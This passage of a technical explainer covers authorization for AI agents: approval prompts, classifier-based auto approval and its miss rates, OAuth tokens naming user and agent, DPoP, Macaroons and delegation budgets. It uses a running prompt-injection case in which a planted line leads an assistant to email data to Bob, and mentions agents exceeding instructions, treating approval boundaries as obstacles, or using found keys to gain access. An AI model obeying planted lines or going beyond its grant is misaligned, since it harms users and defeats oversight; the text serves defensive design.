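A system can also reuse an earlier approval. Yan describes Conleash, which reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments, so approval to mail Alice need not extend to mailing Bob. A system could go further and predict what the user would decide. To this end, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies the factors behind people's decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A system that learned from such approvals would keep approving requests the user had stopped reading.

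An agent with risk-based prompts asks for approval only before sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before Anthropic released its own classifier. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Yan tested a similar arrangement with 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group approved every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

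| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model selected every unrequested action for review, but people approved nearly half of them. Standing rules did worse, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so postponed the decision. In the standing-rules group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. Yan's design does not show why this group approved more when asked. Some participants were also recruited for this group alone, which weakens the comparison.

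These participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, their sessions were short, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Many of the unrequested actions were mild. Someone who approves a $12 insurance policy may want it, in which case the approval is a valid extension of the grant, not a mistake.

### Letting a classifier decide

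The most drastic way to reduce approval prompts is to have another model answer them. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, file reads, searches and edits inside the project run without review, and a classifier judges most other actions. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

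In the report task, such a classifier could compare the instruction "only to Alice" with a call that emails Bob, and block the message without access to the planted line. But it would also lack access to the company directory, so it would have trouble verifying that an address belongs to Alice.

Error rates depend heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target or degree of risk was not. Their results are much worse than Anthropic's:

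| Test of auto mode | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary use by its employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic: real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions that changed something | 253 | Missed 81.0% of dangerous actions |
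| Ji and colleagues: only the actions that reached the classifier | 160 | Missed 70.3% and blocked 31.9% of harmless actions |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload. It is partly due to file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the changes and never reached the classifier. Their test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic reported strengthening the classifier against synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, which reduced misses on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases. Adding the second stage raised the miss rate on those cases from 6.6% to 17%, but the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

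In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Replacing the person with a classifier therefore doesn't settle how far an instruction or an earlier approval extends.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The comparison may overstate auto mode's relative safety. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have included more of that work.

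Wu, Chen and colleagues propose Caper, a system for checking commands whose text conceals their effects. It runs each command in a sandbox, gives a model a short report of what happened, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. On a set of 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8–21.2% with six existing systems. When the researchers hid harmful behaviour inside a project's tools, Caper's rate was 7.8% and the others' were 35.3–94.1%. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. One of the six systems was auto mode with a substitute model as its classifier, so its score may not match the product's. Caper also relies on being able to undo what it runs. Nobody can undo a delivered email, so the sandbox disables outside network access, and if a command tried to send one, Caper could report only the attempt to contact the mail service.

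Automated approval also changes the evidence, because when a reviewing model lets a message to Bob through, no person has consented to that message. At most, the user chose automatic review, and it may have been on by default. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan unless the settings specify otherwise. OpenAI calls the equivalent feature in Codex "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it leaves the sandbox's limits in place. OpenAI uses a separate agent as the reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

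Organizations can still require a person's approval for particular actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, explicit "ask" and "deny" rules take effect before the classifier. A company could therefore require a prompt for every outgoing message and leave other decisions to auto mode.

### Requests for passwords

Some requests to the user during a task are for information rather than permission. The Model Context Protocol has an elicitation feature that lets a connected service ask the user questions while the agent works. Fisher and Galluzzo consider it useful for keeping an agent on course, but warn that an agent could also use it to ask for login details and then impersonate the user.

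The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) forbids services from requesting passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials through an ordinary form. Services must instead direct the user to a web page, where she enters the secret in her browser. According to the proposal behind this rule, credentials must never pass through intermediary systems, such as the application that runs the agent. The Agent Client Protocol has a similar ban that also lists private keys and recovery codes. Both protocols allow forms that ask for a name or an email address.

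Vercel, a web hosting company, reports that the July 2026 specification keeps the ban, but that in practice the choice between a form and a web page depends on which the user's application supports. If the assistant's access to the mail service expires halfway through the report, the safe response is to send the user a link to the service's own login page. If she types her password into the conversation instead, the assistant can do anything her account can do, including things she hasn't approved.

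## Credentials that name both the user and the agent

If the user types her mail password into the conversation, the assistant can log in as her. The mail service can still enforce any limits her employer has set on that account, but it cannot detect that a program is writing, so it logs the assistant's messages as hers.

Developers often give an agent an API key instead, a secret string that a program attaches to each request. In the August 2026 NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo say that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. But a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can call the service. It also usually gives broad access. Some services let customers restrict a key to certain operations, but even a restricted key doesn't identify the caller. Fisher and Galluzzo add that people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and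 that an agent trying to reach its goal may find one and use it to gain more access.

Shared credentials also make agents indistinguishable from one another. In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, a post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Deville imagines a company where 100 employees use three AI products, and each product starts ten agents a day for each employee. A service such as GitHub, which hosts software code, would attribute everything those 3,000 daily agents do to 100 employee accounts. If one agent copied private data into a public repository, the company could identify the account but not the agent. Revoking the account's token might also stop several other agents.

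### How OAuth works in the report task

With OAuth, the assistant gets a credential of its own and never handles the password. The application that runs the assistant is the client. The company's login service acts as the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the mail service accepts them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange for agents that connect to tools. Applied to the report task, and leaving out some checks, the steps are:

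1. The assistant's application asks the mail service to send a message, without a token. The service refuses and replies with directions for finding its authorization server and the scope that the request needs, such as "mail.send".
2. The application identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID.
3. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server and requests that scope for that mail service. With the request it sends a scrambled version, or hash, of a random secret that it has just created.
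4. The user logs in and approves the request. She types her password on the login service's own page, so the assistant never receives it.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code.
6. The application exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. The server checks the secret against the hash, so somebody who intercepted only the code could not use it.
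7. The application repeats its request to the mail service, this time with the token. The service checks the token and sends the message.

The user can now withdraw the assistant's access without changing her password. The token also expires, perhaps after an hour. If the reviewer doesn't approve the summary until the next morning, the application needs a new token. It can get one with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it presents only to the authorization server. The user then doesn't have to log in again, but the application has to protect a secret that may stay valid for weeks.

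OAuth gives an application permission to use a service, but it was not designed to identify the user to the application. OpenID Connect extends OAuth to do this. A login service that supports it, called an OpenID Provider, issues an ID token with information about the person who signed in. The assistant's application could use the ID token to confirm which employee it is working for, but it would still need an access token to send mail.

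### Delegation and impersonation

Many access tokens consist of a short list of labelled facts, which the authorization server signs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Decoded, a token for the report task could look like this (real ones usually identify the issuer and the service by web address):

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "report-assistant-17" },
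  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1791385200
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer. The subject, "sub", is the user whose authority the assistant is using, and the actor, "act", is the assistant. The audience, "aud", is the only service that should accept the token. The "scope" field lists the permitted operations, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 15:00 UTC on October 7, 2026.

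Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonating token. The mail service would still accept it for the same operation and period, but would attribute the message to the user alone.

| What the mail service can establish | User's password | Token with only the user | Token with user and agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether an agent is acting | No | Only if it recognizes the client | Yes |
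| Which agent is acting | No | No | Yes, if each agent has its own identifier |
| Which limits apply | Those on the whole account | Scope, audience and expiry | Scope, audience and expiry |

Tobin South, who led the January 2025 paper on authenticated delegation, also edited a longer study for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends replacing impersonation with tokens that identify both the user and the agent. The token can name the agent in the "act" field or in "azp", a field for the application that received the authorization. A gateway in front of the mail service could then log both the person who authorized the message and the agent that sent it.

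If every copy of a desktop assistant has the same client ID, the credential shows which product acted but not which copy. Some systems instead let any application register itself and receive a new ID automatically. South's study criticizes this practice because it creates large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable developer or organization.

Deville argues that OAuth in practice treats tokens as impersonation, which is acceptable for a person's own session but possibly catastrophic for autonomous agents. This is a fair description of common practice but a weak reason to abandon OAuth, since nothing in the protocol prevents an authorization server from adding the agent to the token alongside the user. The post's stronger arguments concern agents that work across several organizations. The Decentralized Identity Foundation promotes an alternative to OAuth.

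The South study similarly finds that existing methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organization, with the user present and one login service that all the tools trust. They may fall short when the agent crosses into another organization or keeps working after the user has left. They also allow for only one user per token. If a team shares the assistant in a chat channel, its members may have different rights to the records, and no widely used protocol covers an agent that acts for all of them at once. The study advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. In a shared channel, the agent would then open only the records that every member may read.

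### A separate token for the delegation

South and colleagues wanted services to receive more information about the agent and what the user had delegated to it. In their design, the user signs in at an OpenID Provider and registers the agent there, or the agent's vendor registers it automatically. The user then issues a delegation token that refers to one token about her and another about the agent.

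| Token | Contents | What a service can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the user, signed by the OpenID Provider | The provider authenticated this person | Whether she wants an agent to do anything |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's identifier, and possibly its capabilities, limitations and documentation | This is the registered agent, with these stated properties | Whether the stated properties are true |
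| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits of the delegation and its expiry, signed by the user | The holder of the user's key authorized this agent within these limits | Whether she read the limits, and whether a particular action serves her purpose |

The references can be hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the other tokens. If someone attached the delegation token to a different agent, that agent's token would produce a different fingerprint and the check would fail. The delegation token can also carry a summary of the agent's goal, an address for checking whether the user has revoked the token, and another for reporting what the agent did.

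South and colleagues use a hypothetical physician to show why a service might want details about an agent. The physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats the login as the physician's and opens the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the record and adds a routine caveat that the physician overlooks. An agent-ID token that listed this limitation would have let the portal flag the video for human review.

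The user signs the delegation herself, whereas in the OAuth exchange above the authorization server signs everything. Her signature would be evidence that the login service had not invented the grant. South and colleagues also say that it would ensure that she knowingly granted the listed privileges, which claims too much, since people can sign a list without reading it, just as they click "allow". Most people do not manage signing keys, so software would probably have to keep the key for them, and whoever controlled that software could sign in their name.

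Login services already issue user ID tokens, but the agent-ID and delegation tokens were proposals, and the paper reports no deployment or test of them. South and colleagues acknowledge that the user might have to sign in separately for every service, much as people do when setting up a new email program. The agent could skip those logins by presenting the delegation token directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token was still current.

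### Stolen tokens, finer limits and software identity

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. In 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat application, in this way. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key. The assistant's application creates a public and private key pair, keeps the private key and proves to the authorization server that it has that key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the application signs a short proof that covers the type of request, its destination and the time. The mail service accepts the token only with a proof from the right key, so a thief who copies the token out of a log cannot use it.

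Fisher and Galluzzo say that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. It does not help if the thief also takes the private key, which is a real risk when the application stores the token and key in the same unprotected folder. DPoP also does not stop prompt injection. If a planted line causes the assistant to write to Bob, the application signs that request with its own key and the proof is valid. According to the South study, the OpenID Foundation's security rules for banking and other high-risk services already require DPoP or a comparable method. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) contains NIST's draft recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers. NIST (2026) announced the final guidelines on September 15.

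Rich Authorization Requests address the breadth of scopes such as "mail.send". Instead of naming only a type of operation, the application can send a structured description of what it wants to do:

```json
{
  "type": "outgoing-mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "alice-partner-org",
  "attachment": "hash-of-approved-summary",
  "max_messages": 1
}
```

The user approves this description, and the authorization server can put it in the token. The mail service then has the information it needs to refuse a message to Bob. To use that information, its developers must define a request type with fields for recipients and attachments, and the service must check every message against those fields and count messages to enforce the maximum of one. The standard supplies a format for such limits, but a service that supports only "mail.send" will still deliver to anyone.

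The application also has to request this token near the end of the task, because it cannot compute the hash of the approved summary until the reviewer has approved it. Deville gives a similar example from Nicola Gallo, who co-chairs the foundation's group on AI agents. An agent books a rental car to match a flight, then has to cancel the car because the flight becomes unavailable. Permission to cancel any booking would have been too broad, and nobody could have named this booking in advance. Deville proposes that the rental company issue a credential when the car is booked that lets only that agent cancel only that booking.

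DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests both assume that the authorization server can recognize the assistant's application. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, makes this possible for workloads, which are programs that run on an organization's own infrastructure. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, checks where and how a program is running, then issues a short-lived identity document that SPIRE renews automatically. The assistant can present this document to other services instead of a stored key.

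A SPIFFE identity covers only the program, so the user's authority has to come from a separate token. It also depends on knowledge of the infrastructure. The company can vouch for a program on its own machines, but Alice's organization cannot inspect those machines and would have to trust the company. According to the South study, identifying the program may not be enough for a service to assess an agent's risk, and the service may also need details of the underlying model, its version and its capabilities. Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems designed for agents, but the study found that they work together only to a limited extent.

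### Where the standards stand

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits, although one developer can account for many downloads. Support for authorization is optional, and the protocol's authorization rules are meant for services that an agent reaches over the web. A service on the user's machine should take its credentials from the local environment, so a local assistant may use whatever keys the user has stored there.

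Under the July 2026 rules for web services, the client must state which service it wants a token for, and the service must reject tokens issued for any other. The rules also discourage automatic registration, which produced anonymous clients, in favor of a client ID that is a web address where the developer publishes a description of the application. This links the client to whoever controls the address, but not to a particular running agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, not new concepts.

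The rules require bearer tokens but not an "act" field, so a token that identifies only the user can comply. They also let permissions build up during a task. When a service refuses a request for lack of scope, the client should ask for the missing scope together with everything it requested before. That way, the assistant keeps its access to the records when it asks for access to mail. But by the end of a long task, its token may allow much more than the current step needs.

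The identities of the user and the agent can also be lost when the agent reaches a system through another service. Suppose the assistant reaches the company's mail system through a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol. The connector must not pass on the assistant's token, so it needs its own credential for the mail system. The South study found no standard method for this in 2025, and developers often built their own. If the connector uses one API key for everybody, the mail system's log will show only the connector, even though the assistant's token correctly identified both the user and the agent.

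*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026), announced on August 22, commits the Model Context Protocol's maintainers to finalizing DPoP and defining a recommended method for agent identity and delegation. An earlier roadmap from the same year had listed DPoP among proposals that the maintainers would review as time permitted. The new roadmap also acknowledges that existing services rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, and that the protocol's authorization rules assume "a person with a browser at consent time".

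Companies can already avoid some of those browser logins by using an extension to the Model Context Protocol that its maintainers now call stable. An organization grants access to connected services centrally through its own login service, and employees find the services available when they first sign in. An administrator approves the connections instead of each user. This spares employees many prompts, but a token for the report assistant may exist even though the user never approved that connection.

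If the agent needs a new permission after the user has left her desk, it can use Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard that sends the request to her phone or another device. The agent continues with other work until she answers. The request can include a short explanation, which helps if hours have passed since she set the task.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has already standardized DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests and token exchange, the extension that defines "act". There is no agreed way to combine these parts for agents. The proposal closest to the report task is a draft called "OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users", which the South study cited in October 2025 as a way to obtain a token that identifies both the user and the agent. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft is not a standard. In August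 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo still described two related efforts as emerging. One concerns the identity of programs that work across several systems. The other lets an application use proof of an employee's company login to obtain a token from another service. Even OAuth 2.1, the version the Model Context Protocol relies on, appears in the July rules as a draft.

### What a valid token leaves open

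Suppose that the company adopts all the finished parts except Rich Authorization Requests. The assistant has a token with both identities and a key to prove possession, and then it reads the planted line asking for a copy to go to Bob. For a request $r$ with token $t$, the mail service $s$ applies roughly this test:

$$\text{valid}(t) \;\wedge\; \text{aud}(t) = s \;\wedge\; \text{now} < \text{exp}(t) \;\wedge\; \text{need}(r) \subseteq \text{scope}(t)$$

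Here $\text{valid}(t)$ means that the signature and the proof of possession are correct, and $\text{need}(r)$ is the set of scopes that the request requires. Sending mail to any recipient requires "mail.send", so the message to Bob passes, as it did with the general mail credential in Zhou and Zhang's example. The token proves that the authorization server gave this agent permission to send mail for this user, but it contains nothing about why the agent is sending this message.

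A detailed authorization request lets the service check the recipient, so the message to Bob fails. The service can check only the details included in the request. If the request names Alice but not the attachment, the assistant could still send her the raw records.

Two valid tokens can also allow a leak when used together. The assistant needs one to read the records and another to send mail. The record store checks only the reading and the mail service checks only the sending, so each can approve its part of the leak. Dmitri Zagidulin, whom Deville interviewed, calls this the patchwork problem and argues that it is one reason agents need identifiers. An identifier would let an investigator connect the two events afterwards, but preventing the leak would require tracking the data from one service to the other, which neither token does.

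For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed to record more of the user's purpose. According to the South study, the user's instruction becomes a signed "intent mandate", and her approval of a specific purchase becomes a signed "cart mandate". A seller or an investigator can compare the two. If the user authorized a purchase in advance, the agent may create the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the intent mandate's conditions. The comparison is then less useful if those conditions are vague. For example, a mandate to buy "a cheap flight to London" leaves the agent to decide what counts as cheap.

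### Services that do not recognize the agent

An employer can register the agents it runs, but an online shop has little control over the agents its customers use. If a customer has shared her password with her agent, the shop may have trouble telling the two apart. The problem is worst with agents that operate a web browser, such as OpenAI's Operator, because they click the same buttons as a person and bypass the controls a company places on its programming interface. Password managers do not solve this, because even when 1Password fills in a login without revealing the password to the agent, the website still receives an ordinary customer login.

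Some agents identify themselves in the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. South and colleagues consider this insufficient because the website cannot verify it. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, has the agent's platform sign its web requests so that a site can confirm which company's platform is visiting. That could keep a legitimate shopping agent from being mistaken for a malicious bot. The signature doesn't identify the customer, so the shop still needs separate evidence that the customer authorized the purchase.

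The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is exploring agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but Fisher and Galluzzo say the work is at an early stage. They expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. People have an incentive to do so because many websites block automated visitors. An agent that identifies itself may be turned away, while one that logs in as its user gets through.

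Identifying every agent would reduce users' privacy. If an assistant contacts 30 websites to plan a holiday and presents a token linked to its user at each, those sites can connect the visits to a named person, including visits she could have made anonymously. The OpenID Provider can do this even more easily. South and colleagues warn that a provider such as Google or Facebook, which handles every login, could track an agent's activity across services and build a detailed profile of its user.

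One remedy is to require identification only when an agent uses somebody's authority. An agent reading a public timetable, for example, would not need it. South and colleagues also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal use, so that a service could reject an attempt to use information from company documents in a personal form. When services need to recognize a returning user, the provider can give each service a different pseudonym for that user. The services then can't match their records by identifier, although the provider can still connect the pseudonyms.

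With verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, logins don't all have to go through one provider. An issuer signs a set of facts, and the user or agent can later present only those that a service needs. For example, an agent could prove that it may read certain medical data without revealing whose agent it is. South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect has better-tested support for renewing and revoking tokens, and they expect many systems to combine the two.

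Hiding the user from the service also makes it harder to find her after something goes wrong. If the summary reaches Bob and the mail service has logged only a pseudonym, an investigator has to ask the provider whose it is. The provider can answer only if it has kept the link between person and pseudonym, which would also let it track her.

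## When agents pass authority to other agents

A token that identifies the user and the assistant covers only part of the report task. The assistant also asks a reviewing agent to check the draft, and the reviewing agent opens the record store to compare the figures with the originals. The user's request has now passed through two agents before it reaches the service. What the record store can establish depends on what the reviewing agent presents:

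| Credential presented | User | Assistant | Reviewing agent | Limits that the store can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewing agent's own API key | Unknown | Unknown | Known | Those on the key, whatever the user's own rights are |
| The assistant's token, passed along | Known | Known | Unknown | Those in the assistant's token |
| A new token that names only the user | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Those in the new token |
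| A new token that names the user and both agents | Known | Known | Known | Those in the new token |

The API key is the most dangerous option. If it gives access to payroll files that the user cannot read, she could see them by telling her assistant to have the reviewer "check" them. Security researchers call a program in the reviewer's position a *confused deputy*, because it is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

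If the assistant passes its token to the reviewer, the user's limits still apply, but anything the reviewer reads appears in the log under the assistant's name. If the token is tied to the assistant's private key, the reviewer can't use it unless the assistant shares the key too.

OAuth's token exchange extension allows the last option by nesting one "act" field inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "user-4821",
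  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent-03",
    "act": { "sub": "report-assistant-17" }
  },
  "aud": "record-store",
  "scope": "records.read"
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the request, and the inner actor is the agent that delegated to it. However, Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. The token can name both agents and still carry a scope as wide as the one the assistant started with. Like the mail token, it also does not include a purpose, so the record store cannot tell whether an agent is reading records for the comparison the assistant requested or because of a line planted in the draft.

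South and colleagues suggest that the first agent describe its limits to the second in ordinary language. The second agent turns the description into rules for its own environment and returns a receipt listing its actions and the resources it used. This could help when two organizations have different policies, but the limits hold only if the second agent interprets them correctly and has not been compromised.

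### Carrying the context unchanged

Transaction Tokens are meant to keep information from being lost between services. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) describe them in *Transaction Tokens*, an IETF draft that had reached its eleventh version by July 30. A Transaction Token is a short-lived signed token that identifies a user or a program and carries certain parameters of the original call. This authorization context should stay constant through the whole chain of calls, and each service uses the token to authorize the next call.

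The previous section described a connector that used one API key for everybody, which left the mail system with no record of the user or the assistant. If the company's services used Transaction Tokens, the connector could pass the mail system a token containing the user's identity and Alice's address. The mail system could then log the user and, if its developers had written the check, refuse a message to Bob.

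The tokens work within one trust domain, which has exactly one logical service for issuing them. Alice's organization is outside the company's domain, so a request between the two would need some other arrangement. Because their context stays constant, the tokens suit transactions whose details are known at the start. If the reviewing agent discovers halfway through that it needs another folder, the company presumably has to issue a new token.

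### Adding limits that nobody can remove

Keeping the context constant does not reduce anyone's authority. The reviewing agent needs less access than the assistant, so the assistant should pass on only part of what it has. *Attenuation* is the rule that a principal can never pass on more authority than it has.

A Macaroon is a credential whose holder can restrict what it permits without asking the service that issued it. Each restriction is called a caveat. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed it as a more flexible replacement for web cookies, which are easy to steal and carry broad authority. Macaroons are built from nested, chained message authentication codes (MACs), short fingerprints that nobody can compute without the right key.

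Suppose the record store gives the assistant a Macaroon for reading records. The store has a secret key $k$ and computes a first fingerprint $s_0$ from it and an identifier. Each caveat $c$ then produces a new fingerprint, with the previous one as the key:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{MAC}(k, \text{id}) \qquad s_1 = \mathrm{MAC}(s_0, c_1) \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{MAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

The assistant adds the caveat "only the sales records" and gives the reviewing agent the identifier, the caveat and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. The reviewing agent can add a second caveat, such as "until 15:00", before it passes the Macaroon to a third agent. It cannot remove the first caveat, because that would require $s_0$, which it cannot compute from $s_1$. When the store receives the Macaroon, it recomputes the fingerprints from $k$ and checks every caveat. A planted line could still make the reviewing agent ask for the payroll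 files, but the store would refuse the request.

A holder cannot extend a Macaroon's life by adding a later expiry time. In slides on using Macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) explains that the effective expiry is the earliest of the original time and any that holders have added. Madden also cautions that Macaroons have no formal standard and that the most common library for them is not widely liked.

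The caveats limit only the copy the assistant gives the reviewer. The assistant still holds $s_0$, so they do not restrict an attacker who takes control of the assistant. López-Alt (2013) notes in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* that macaroons are also bearer credentials. A thief can use a stolen macaroon within its caveats, although a caveat can restrict who may present it.

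Delegating with Macaroons also requires choosing the caveats. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that selects a scope by comparing its meaning with the task, then uses Macaroons to keep later agents within that scope. If the selected scope is too broad, the Macaroons will still enforce it, and later agents can receive more authority than the task requires.

### A spending limit that falls

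A limit on folders stays the same however often an agent reads them, but a spending limit changes with use. Suppose the user lets the assistant spend $100 on market data for the report. The assistant buys one dataset and delegates the rest of the shopping to agent B, which delegates part of it to agent C:

| Event | Ceiling on total spending | Spent so far | Still available to the acting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
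| The user authorizes the assistant | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| The assistant spends $30 | $100 | $30 | $70 |
| The assistant delegates to B with a lower ceiling | $80 | $30 | $50 |
| B spends $20 | $80 | $50 | $30 |
| B delegates to C with a lower ceiling | $60 | $50 | $10 |

Although the ceiling falls at each handover, the agents could still overspend if the spending counter were reset. If C received a ceiling of $60 and a counter set to zero, it could spend the full $60 and bring the total to $110. C's counter therefore has to start at the amount the other agents have already spent.

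Muruaga's design applies this rule to six kinds of budget, including the depth of delegation, irreversible effects and computing cost. Software outside the model keeps the accounts. For agent $i$ in the chain, with ceiling $b_i$ and inherited consumption $u_i$, the rule ensures at each handover that

$$b_i - u_i \le b_{i-1} - u_{i-1}$$

because the ceiling cannot rise and the consumption cannot fall. The same software narrows the agent's scope to the part that its delegator's scope and its own role have in common.

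The design also prohibits certain combinations of actions across the chain, such as reading confidential files and then sending something outside the company. Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's call directly into the agent's run to simulate a fully compromised model. The defence cut the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from 75–100% to zero. This result depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair of actions from the list let 39.9% of data thefts through.

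The report task requires a prohibited combination, since the assistant reads company records and then writes to Alice. The user's declared purpose can create an exception, but then the rule no longer stops the assistant from writing to Bob. Some other control would have to check the recipient, because Muruaga's design excludes most checks on the arguments of individual calls.

The checks are fast, with a median of about 0.05 milliseconds on an idle laptop, but agents complete fewer tasks with them in place. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the experiment simulated a person approving sensitive actions. Muruaga also ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and the software allowed or refused each one as intended. These were the designer's own tests, so they mainly show that the code follows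 the design.

### Two agents and one purchase

The inequality compares an agent only with the one that delegated to it, not with other agents that received authority from the same source. If the assistant in the table had delegated to two agents after its first purchase, each with a ceiling of $80 and $30 counted as already spent, each could have spent another $50, bringing total spending to $130.

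Zhou and Zhang describe the simplest version of the problem. A user authorizes an agent to buy one item, and that agent authorizes two purchasing agents to buy one item each. Neither has more authority than the first agent had, so each delegation satisfies attenuation, but together they can buy two items.

One fix is to divide the budget between agents instead of copying it. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for organizing the work of several agents, an agent that hands over work loses whatever budget it gives to the other agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could transfer minus $20 and end up with $20 more, but the next version fixed this.

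A delegating agent can split a budget between two purchasing agents, but it cannot split a single item. It would have to decide in advance which of them may buy the item, even if the other then finds it first. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record of what remains, in which an agent must reserve an item before buying it. The system has to check the record and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could find one item available and reserve it before the record changed. The first agent to reserve the item takes the record from one to zero, and the system refuses the second.

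This loses some of the convenience of Macaroons. An agent can add a caveat by itself, but to make a reservation it has to contact the system that keeps the shared record, and every purchase has to go through that system.

### Retries and new plans

Suppose the first purchasing agent sends its order and the connection times out. As the first section explained, a fixed identifier for the operation lets the seller ignore a repeat of the same request. But instead of retrying, the agent might decide that the seller is unreliable and order the same dataset from a different one. Even if the agent attaches the old identifier, the second seller will accept the order because it has no record of the first.

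A shared reservation can block some orders that the identifier misses. While the outcome of the first order is unknown, the item stays reserved and uses up the purchase limit. The system then blocks a new plan to order elsewhere, whatever identifier the plan uses, as long as it recognizes the order as a purchase under the same limit.

It is difficult to decide when to release the reservation. If the system releases it at the timeout, the agent may buy the item twice. If the system keeps it indefinitely and the first order never arrived, the agent cannot buy the item at all. Zhou and Zhang recommend asking the seller what happened to the original order or obtaining a record of the outcome, but some services offer neither. A seller may reliably reject duplicates without reporting whether the first order succeeded.

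### Withdrawing authority partway through

The user may change her mind while all this is going on. What revocation can still prevent depends on how far the action has progressed:

| Stage | Effect of revocation | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Blocks it, if the service learns of the revocation in time | Separate controls on copies of data that the agents already hold |
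| After submission | Does not cancel the request | Cancellation by the service that received it |
| Outcome unknown after a timeout | Blocks a retry but does not settle whether the first attempt succeeded | A status check, with the reservation kept until the answer arrives |
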